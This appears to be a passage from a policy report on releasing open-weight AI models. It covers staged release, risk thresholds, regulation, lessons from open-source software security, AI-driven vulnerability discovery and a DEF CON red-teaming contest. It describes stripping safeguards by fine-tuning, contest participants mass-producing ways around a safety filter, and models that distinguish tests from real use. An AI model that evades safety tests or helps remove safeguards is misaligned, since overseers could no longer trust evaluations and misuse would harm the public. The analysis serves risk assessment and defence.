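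The 2024 result for software weaknesses already needs another look. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Defenders have gained as well. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. These developments make the assumptions in the last row of the table less certain, though they don't show that the marginal risk of open models is now high. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove safety later.

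More basically, the framework covers only known threats. Kapoor and colleagues say it does not account for risks nobody has thought of, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate what a release adds to a danger that is discovered only afterwards. The framework also does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so a low or high result does not settle whether to publish.

### Small increases and moving baselines

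Critics of the marginal-risk approach mostly accept that comparisons are useful, but they object to what happens when developers repeat them release after release. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over its previous level, and everyone considers that increase acceptable. After 20 releases, the chance is about 2.7 times what it was at the start, although no single release looked dangerous.

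The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of Bengio and colleagues' report, describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. It also says the total might not rise, because society can improve its defences as models become more capable. Whether the increases accumulate therefore depends partly on how fast those defences improve.

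A percentage increase can also hide the amount of harm involved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, with a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. A model that looks dangerous against the older baseline may look harmless against the newer one. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed as a result.

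This problem is worse for open models because their release can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a closed model, which removes it from the tools available to criminals, but an open-weight model stays available and makes the next release look less risky by comparison. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open release only with the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope".

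An open release can also affect how carefully companies protect their closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined the safety policies that AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six companies considered, explicitly or implicitly, how much risk their models added beyond the risk from competitors' models. Some of these policies allowed a company to weaken its safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with less protection. Microsoft's policy explicitly included available open-weight models in its comparison.

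The companies argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Someone without the hardware or skill may find it difficult to switch from a closed service to an open model. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, a second unsafe model exposes more people to the risk. Williams and colleagues still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and note that the nuclear and transport industries use it. But they find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

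A fixed baseline would make accumulated risk easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", but adds that fixed ones could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

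## The case for opening models in stages and under conditions

A developer that releases a model in stages, with the weights last if at all, lets outsiders look for dangers while it can still restrict access. Supporters want as much outside testing as possible before the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and wrote fluently enough for OpenAI to worry about fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million weights, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups. One group at Cornell University measured how credible people found the model's news articles. Another at the Middlebury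 Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This outcome is hard to interpret, because the same thing would have happened without any precautions if the model was never very dangerous. The delay was also useful only as long as nobody else built an equivalent model. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

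OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss after a delay for further safety tests. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with existing open and closed models, to estimate the worst that someone could do with a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says the delay might set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release. It adds that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, under its own rules and without outside oversight.

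### Access before publication

A developer has several options between running a model as a public service and letting anyone download it. It can host the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where researchers experiment without receiving the weights. It can also let approved researchers download a copy. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of genetic and health data. Researchers must apply to use these collections and follow their security rules.

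A sandbox is safer but may not allow every test a researcher wants to run. Approved downloads allow all of them, but each download creates a copy that can leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, and the developer can't reverse a leak.

The length of a stage matters too. If defenders find a flaw at a rate of *d* per year, the chance that they find it during a stage lasting *s* years is:

1 − e^(−ds)

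Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for 11 days. Testers who would need about ten weeks on average to find a flaw (d = 5) have a 14% chance of finding it in that time. Their chance rises to 71% in three months and 92% in six. A short stage therefore works best when testers already know which danger to look for, as Z.ai's security partners presumably did.

A staged release gives people time to find flaws in the model. Security teams with early access to a model that is good at hacking can also use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software before criminals get the same model.

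### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a detailed attempt to turn this approach into a procedure. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match those of the best models. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many measures in that earlier framework depend on the developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. The new version replaces measures that stop working once the weights are public.

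The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Its thresholds depend on four dimensions.

- **Deployment environment** means where and how people use the model. A downloaded copy may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project, under laws and oversight that the developer did not choose.
- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could cause harm. It includes accidents and faults in the model as well as attackers, who range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
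- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For open weights, the developer must measure what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the model by altering it.
- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because it patches software quickly or screens orders for DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable to publish in one year but not in another. Tse and colleagues give no formula and ask for an overall judgement. They refer to the resilience of the "receiving society", which is hard to apply to a file that people can download anywhere. A developer in a country with good cyber defences would also have to consider hospitals in countries without them.

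Warnings should start at a lower level of capability for open weights than for a closed service, for two main reasons. The developer of a closed service has controls that reduce some of the risk, and publishing the weights gives them to every kind of attacker at once. These attackers also help one another. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered model for someone with no technical skill to download. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the warning level should be, but they think developers might be able to raise it over time if open communities prove good at finding threats.

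The framework covers misuse and accidents but not loss of human control over AI. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk, and say they will add it to the framework if such evidence appears.

### One invented model, stage by stage

Suppose a company wants to publish Heron, an invented model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and tests it on 100 simulated break-ins. The numbers in this example are also invented, since the framework does not set any.

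| Stage | What the company has to establish | Result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which risks an open release adds or worsens | Criminals could attack networks; customers could weaken its refusals by accident while fine-tuning it |
| Thresholds | Where warnings start, given the four dimensions | 40 break-ins for a hosted service, 25 for open weights; 60 is unacceptable for open weights |
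| Analysis | The worst that an altered copy could do, and how much that adds to existing models | 6 break-ins with safeguards, 35 after testers train them away; the best available open model manages 22 |
| Evaluation | Whether the release is green, yellow or red | Yellow: restricted or staged release only |
| Mitigation | What reduces the risk before release, or still works afterwards | Early access for 30 security teams; a new version trained without hacking exercises |
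| Governance | Who is responsible, and who can check the decision | A committee inside the company, an outside audit, published test results and a contact for reporting incidents |

Heron scores 6 as a hosted service, below the warning level of 40, so the company can launch it with standard precautions. It scores 35 as a download, above the warning level of 25. The score is higher for the download because users can remove the model's refusals, and the warning level is lower because the company can't monitor use and the range of users is wider.

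The security teams use Heron for eight weeks and find serious holes in widely used software, and the software makers fix most of them. Heron still scores 35 because the model has not changed. The company can now argue that society is more resilient, so a score of 35 has become acceptable. It can also finish the new version and test it again, which the framework requires after any material change. If the new version scores 24 even after testers remove its safeguards, the company can publish it as a green release. If neither approach lowers the risk enough, Heron remains a hosted service.

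The company needs a green rating before the last step, publication, because publication ends the restrictions that made a yellow release tolerable. Under the framework, a green release must be broadly acceptable even in "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants".

Tse and colleagues also want developers to choose training data carefully, give auditors full access to the weights and compare the model with existing tools before release. The testing they ask for depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one far behind them needs only simple tests.

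After release, the company can watch for altered versions of Heron on public websites. It can also look for abuse on its own hosted service, since people with private copies may be trying similar things. It can share warnings with other companies. If it discovers in the third month that an altered copy completes 70 break-ins, Heron moves into the red zone, but the company can no longer suspend the release. It can warn likely victims and ask websites to remove the altered copies. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped.

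They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not say which test results would have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights. The release looks good by a standard that Z.ai helped write, although that does not make the procedure wrong. A more convincing test would be a case where a developer followed the framework and decided not to publish.

### Shared standards for openness

Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on risk, but they put a heavier burden of proof on the developer. They would open a model only if credible evidence shows that people can manage its risks effectively. Tse and colleagues ask the developer to weigh benefits against added risks, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

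*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of what can happen when each company decides for itself. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered its R1 model for download with few restrictions, and an updated version scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if the two models were equally dangerous, Anthropic's caution would have done little to stop people from getting the same help from R1.

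Özcan and colleagues therefore want government AI safety institutes to develop common tests and thresholds. They suggest using safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. International standards bodies could eventually formalize such requirements, but they work slowly compared with AI development.

Agreeing on thresholds would be difficult even for experts. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, while RAND examined general language models and gave a much more urgent warning. An institute might set a different threshold depending on which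 report it relied on.

### Law and policy at the end of 2026

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It proposed watching the capabilities of the best closed models as one warning sign, since open models were likely to catch up within months or years. This approach treats the release of a closed model as an early stage in the release of similar open ones. It gives governments time to prepare, provided somebody tests the closed model for the relevant danger.

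The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Companies that offer general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. The Act waives this for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

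The exemption ends when a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly 12% of the limit. Developers of models above the limit have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply, acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor downloaded models. The code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warnings to downstream developers. A developer can meet the Act's requirements without releasing the model in stages.

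Someone who modifies a model can take on the legal duties of its provider if the change is large enough. The European Commission's guidance generally sets the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who posts a copy without them would probably fall below the threshold.

The United States now has a form of staged release, but mainly for closed models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models. The government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners and helps choose them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order rules out using these provisions to require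 a licence for publishing a model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that several large developers had already agreed to reviews by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's summary of US press reports, adds that these models could face review later if their abilities jump. The text was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

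If these reports are right, the US government reviews releases that companies can reverse and exempts those they cannot, the opposite of what Tse and colleagues recommend. The exemption makes more sense while open models are clearly behind closed ones. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that they trail by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. But a review of a closed model shows only roughly what a later open model will be able to do. The agenda also prioritizes testing open-weight models before release to see what they can do after deliberate retraining for harm.

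US policy also encourages domestic open models, partly to compete with Chinese ones. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not banned these models outright but was restricting them in other ways, including by barring government purchases. Export controls can't retrieve published weights, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work at certain chokepoints.

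Some US states favour binding rules, such as New York's RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047. Tse and colleagues report that China's national committee for cybersecurity standards wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of open release object that staged access gives too much power to whoever chooses the testers. Even if an independent body chose them, requiring credentials would exclude talented hobbyists. The secrecy of the American framework has added to this concern. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave companies.

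Invited testers may also miss flaws that the wider public would find. Suppose the public would find a certain flaw five times a year on average, and the invited testers once. After six months, the invited testers have a 39% chance of having found it, compared with 92% for the public. If the developer then publishes the weights, the public can start looking for the flaw six months late, but the developer can fix the flaws that the invited testers did find before anyone has a copy. The objection is stronger if the developer never publishes the weights, because the public can then never run the deeper tests.

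Staged release also fits poorly with open development. Marin publishes its work as it goes, and a project that also posts checkpoints during training has no finished model to hold back. Such a project could publish its data choices and code at once but keep the weights until it has tested them. Outsiders could still object to a bad decision early, but they could not trace how a flaw developed across checkpoints. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access takes continuing investment and staff, which a small project may not have.

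Critics of open release, by contrast, worry that a series of careful steps may make the last one look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that even tests of how well safeguards resist tampering can mislead reviewers. A test before release also covers only attack methods that exist at the time. If someone invents a better way to fine-tune Heron a year later, its score may rise from 24 to 50 without any change to the published file. The company can repeat the test and announce the result, but it cannot return to the previous stage.

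Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access. Most of the world would then be without those models, and supporters of openness can reasonably ask who would check the companies and governments that still had them.

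## What open-source software shows about finding flaws

Supporters of open AI, including the AI Alliance, often appeal to the record of open-source software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) summed up the argument: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the longer version, Raymond claims that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly find the cause of almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

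Raymond drew on the history of Linux and on his own work on fetchmail, a program that collects email. Users of such a program notice when a message goes missing. But many security flaws do nothing until an attacker sends an input that no ordinary user would, so even a program with millions of users can have very few people who would notice such a flaw.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Attackers can read public code too. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, explains a theorem he proved in 2002, when he was a security researcher at Cambridge University. It states that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, under four assumptions:

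- The system has enough bugs for statistics to apply.
- The bugs are independent and follow the same statistical distribution.
- People discover them at random.
- Developers fix each bug as soon as someone finds it.

The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. If testers come across a bug at an average rate of E per hour, the chance that it is still hidden after t hours of testing is e^(−Et).
2. Testers find the easy bugs first, so progress slows. After long testing, the rate at which further tests expose any of the remaining bugs is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. To halve that rate, testers have to put in as many hours again as they have already spent.
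3. Hiding the source code makes each bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the source but the attacker does not, the attacker finds bugs at a rate of only K/(λt).
4. If the testers worked without the source as well, their t hours were worth only t/λ. Putting t/λ in place of t turns K/(λt) back into K/t.

Suppose K is 1, λ is 5 and testers spend 10,000 hours on a program. If the program is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining bug. If it is closed, the testers find only as many bugs as they would have found in 2,000 hours with the source, so more remain. An attacker with the source could find one of these in about 2,000 hours, but without it needs about 10,000, the same as for the open program.

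A software company's own staff can read its closed code, but Anderson expects outside testers to put in so many more hours that this advantage soon stops mattering.

He did not think real systems met these conditions, and he used the theorem to identify what makes one kind of system safer than the other. The table gives his main examples.

| What upsets the balance | How |
|---|---|
| Timing | When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, attackers can quickly check whether it works on public code. Vendors and customers often delay fixes. |
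| New code | Each new feature brings new bugs, and commercial vendors may add features faster. |
| Related bugs | One discovery can lead to many others. After researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect bank PINs, others soon followed. |
| Care and skill | Programmers may write better code when they know strangers will read it. |
| Quality of testing | Users of open software may report problems better. Hostile testers find more than evaluators whom the vendor pays. |
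| Incentives | Vendors may keep quiet about a bug until bad publicity forces them to fix it. |
| Uneven attention | Volunteers fix what annoys them, while an enemy government can concentrate on a dull component that nobody else examines. |

Anderson also shows why defenders can lose even when they work much harder. Suppose a system has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, but the chance of having removed the one the attacker uses is only 0.1%.

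### How long flaws survived

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether searching for flaws makes software noticeably safer. If it does, people should find flaws less often as a program ages. He could not rule out that the rate stays constant for years.

Rescorla's data covered two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 6.2. Only Red Hat showed a decline, and he noted that other factors could explain it. The comparison gives little support to either side because it covers just four products and the database he used did not reliably record when each flaw first entered the code.

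Andy Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided the dating problem by studying OpenBSD, an open operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change. They merged the project's list of vulnerabilities with four public databases, then searched the old source code by hand to find out when each flaw appeared and when someone fixed it. This gave them 140 vulnerabilities over the period from May 1998 to November 2005.

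Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of those 87. But reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model of software reliability to estimate that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the period.

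The researchers did not know how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were, so a fall in reports could mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were searching. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. It concluded that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Old public code therefore seems to improve, though slowly. Neither study included a closed product for comparison, so they cannot show whether openness was the reason.

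Anderson offers a rough comparison from the early 2000s, when people reported about 50 vulnerabilities a year in Windows and about as many in Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by his theory it should have had far more testing and far fewer flaws. He suspected that Linux made up the difference with better code and better testing. Counts of reported flaws are weak evidence for this because they leave out undiscovered flaws.

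### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw entered general use with version 1.0.1 in March 2012. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The programmer had left out a check on the message's length, and the colleague who reviewed the change missed the error.

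The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, after the faulty code had been available for anyone to read for just over two years. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. Mehta was examining the source code, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests running systems from outside, without needing the source. Only a few people maintained OpenSSL, mostly with very little funding, and the companies that depended on it had generally assumed somebody else was checking it.

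The XZ Utils backdoor was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer did most of the work on it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, while other accounts pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish new versions. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained hidden code that would have let its author run commands on many Linux servers.

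Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of database software when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and announced it on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted an infected release.

The project's openness let a stranger gain control of it, but also let Freund, another stranger, investigate a small delay without asking anyone's permission. Freund wasn't reviewing the code for security, though, and the attacker had taken care to hide the harmful code from people who were. It was in compressed test files that no human can read, and part of the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. Reviewers who read all the ordinary source code would probably have missed it.

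### What AI found in old code

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, giving selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was for them to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe their own searches with the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They had it rank a program's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then started separate copies on different files. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test possible flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

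The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. OpenBSD had added the affected feature in 1998, so the flaw was probably there for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and their figures could not include it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers had tested for years with millions of random files.

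Other companies made similar discoveries. Researchers at the security firm Aisle found a minor flaw in curl, a free tool that transfers data for billions of devices. According to *CURL CVE 2026 8932* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, the flaw had been there since version 7.7, which is about 25 years old.

Some flaws survive for decades in public code, which is hard to reconcile with Raymond's slogan, at least if "enough eyeballs" means the number that real projects attract. But public code also let Anthropic search more than 1,000 open projects. Closed code has plenty of flaws too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including 400 in the internet company Cloudflare's own systems. Anthropic does not say how much code they searched, so nobody can use these numbers to compare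 open and closed software.

Carlini and colleagues add that the model can analyse closed programs without their source code. In Anderson's terms, such a tool lowers λ. If λ fell from 5 to 1, the attacker in the earlier example would need 2,000 hours to break the closed program instead of 10,000, because its testers had missed more bugs.

### The maintainers' response

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, recorded the totals Anthropic published in May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

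| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The first explanation is weaker now that more than five months have passed. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the May total, about 60% of that total would still lack a known patch. The true share may be somewhat lower because Anthropic has stopped counting some duplicate and withdrawn reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

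In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that others can later check that nobody has altered the report, but the fingerprint does not help anyone judge the finding while the report is secret.

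How quickly flaws get fixed seems to depend a good deal on who fixes them. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and outsiders who find flaws have to report them and wait for a fix. But Mozilla, which has paid developers, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, which is also open source. Staffing may explain more of the difference than openness does.

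In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes the first report he received from the AI model Mythos, in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and his team accepted one, of low severity. He called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing, but wrote that AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older tools.

On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher reported a more serious flaw that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, writes that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The small, experienced team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward to 14 October, but users still waited 29 days for the fix.

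In November, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent curl 45 reports of suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. The scanner was good at finding bugs but bad at judging which ones put users at risk. Anthropic says 94% of the findings its outside reviewers checked were valid, but the reviewers count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports, or 91%, were valid.

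Stenberg says false reports have almost disappeared since the spring, and that large numbers of accurate ones are harder to deal with. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to recover. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws. Curl's maintainers were running out of time for fixes, which take work even if they are obvious to someone, as Raymond expected.

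### Where the analogy fails

A model's weights are more like the unreadable test files in XZ Utils than like source code. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers (2024) argues that this makes access to weights less useful than access to code. Mehta could read a few lines of OpenSSL and see that a check was missing. Withers considers it impractical to isolate a particular bug or backdoor among a model's billions of weights, though he agrees that having the weights seems to help people find strong attacks.

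Flaws are also harder to confirm in a model than in ordinary software. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool confirms them automatically. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it might answer the same question safely 499 times and dangerously once. A tester who asks that question 100 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the dangerous answer. After an attempted fix, the developer would need about 1,500 safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 500, and the result would apply only to that wording of the question.

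Anderson's theorem depends on a consistent definition of a bug, but curl's maintainers already disagree with an AI scanner's classification of which bugs are vulnerabilities. People may not even agree on whether a model's answer is harmful.

Software and AI models differ most in how developers repair them. Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a length check, which left the rest of OpenSSL working as before. A model has no single line to fix, because the weights behind one behaviour also affect others. Developers normally train the model further on better examples, but the flaw may remain when a prompt is worded differently, or the model may get worse at something else. Anderson's assumption that developers fix each bug as soon as someone finds it was already unrealistic for software, and it is even less realistic for models.

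The comparison with open-source software works better for the readable materials around a model, such as the code that prepares its training data. A reviewer can find a mistake in that code much as Mehta found Heartbleed. A programmer can then correct it in a few lines, but the correction affects only models trained afterwards.

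## Public testing events and shared reporting of AI flaws

From 2023 on, several organisers held public contests in which large crowds looked for flaws in AI models, usually for prize money. These contests give some idea of what many testers can find and how much work it takes to check their findings. They can't settle whether publishing a model's weights helps, because nobody has run the same contest with and without published weights.

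### Two days with OLMo

In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, competed to find flaws in OLMo, a predecessor of Ai2's Olmo 3. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the perspective of the judges, who came from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

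Participants typically questioned OLMo through a chat page, collected its answers, and wrote a report arguing that the answers contradicted the model's documentation. The judges needed clear claims to compare the answers with, so the organisers prepared a new model card that combined OLMo's test scores with a description of what the model was for. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a second model that screens questions and answers, to block any that were harmful.

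The judges asked whether the flaw in each report was important (significance), whether the evidence supported it (evidence), and whether it contradicted the documentation (consistency).

Reviewers returned most reports at the first review because they failed on significance. Typically, the participant had used a known type of trick and found a single prompt that produced a harmful answer. Since a model's answers vary, a single example may be luck. If a participant disguises 50 different forbidden requests in the same way and gets 30 answers, the filter has a systematic weakness, but if they get only one, they have learned very little.

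McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who kept submitting single prompts and grew frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges introduced bounties of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce ways around the filter at $50 each, so at the end of the day the judges stopped paying the smaller bounty for that kind of attack. This annoyed the engineer again, but after several conversations with the judges he won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned a total of $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early small payments.

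Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without attacking the model. The model card appeared to allow using OLMo for legal advice, and OLMo readily gave it, including some that was wrong or invented. Ai2 had ruled out this use in other documents, but the participants had not seen them. The judges added the restriction to the model card. Lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that other chatbots had made up, so the warning addressed a known kind of harm, though it can only help people who read it.

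### Checking the reports

Anyone at the conference could question the model, but only a small team could decide which reports were right. A single panel reading all 200 reports in turn over two eight-hour days would have had less than five minutes for each. The judges therefore began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They also had to run a kind of help desk, because most participants had never written such a report. In several cases, spot checks showed that a participant's data did not support their argument.

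Some decisions required special knowledge. The judges had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether an answer that is taboo in one country but acceptable in another counts as harmful. They could consult legal experts, and most participants were hackers who sent in similar reports. A model with millions of users would attract much more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a certain use should consider prohibiting that use.

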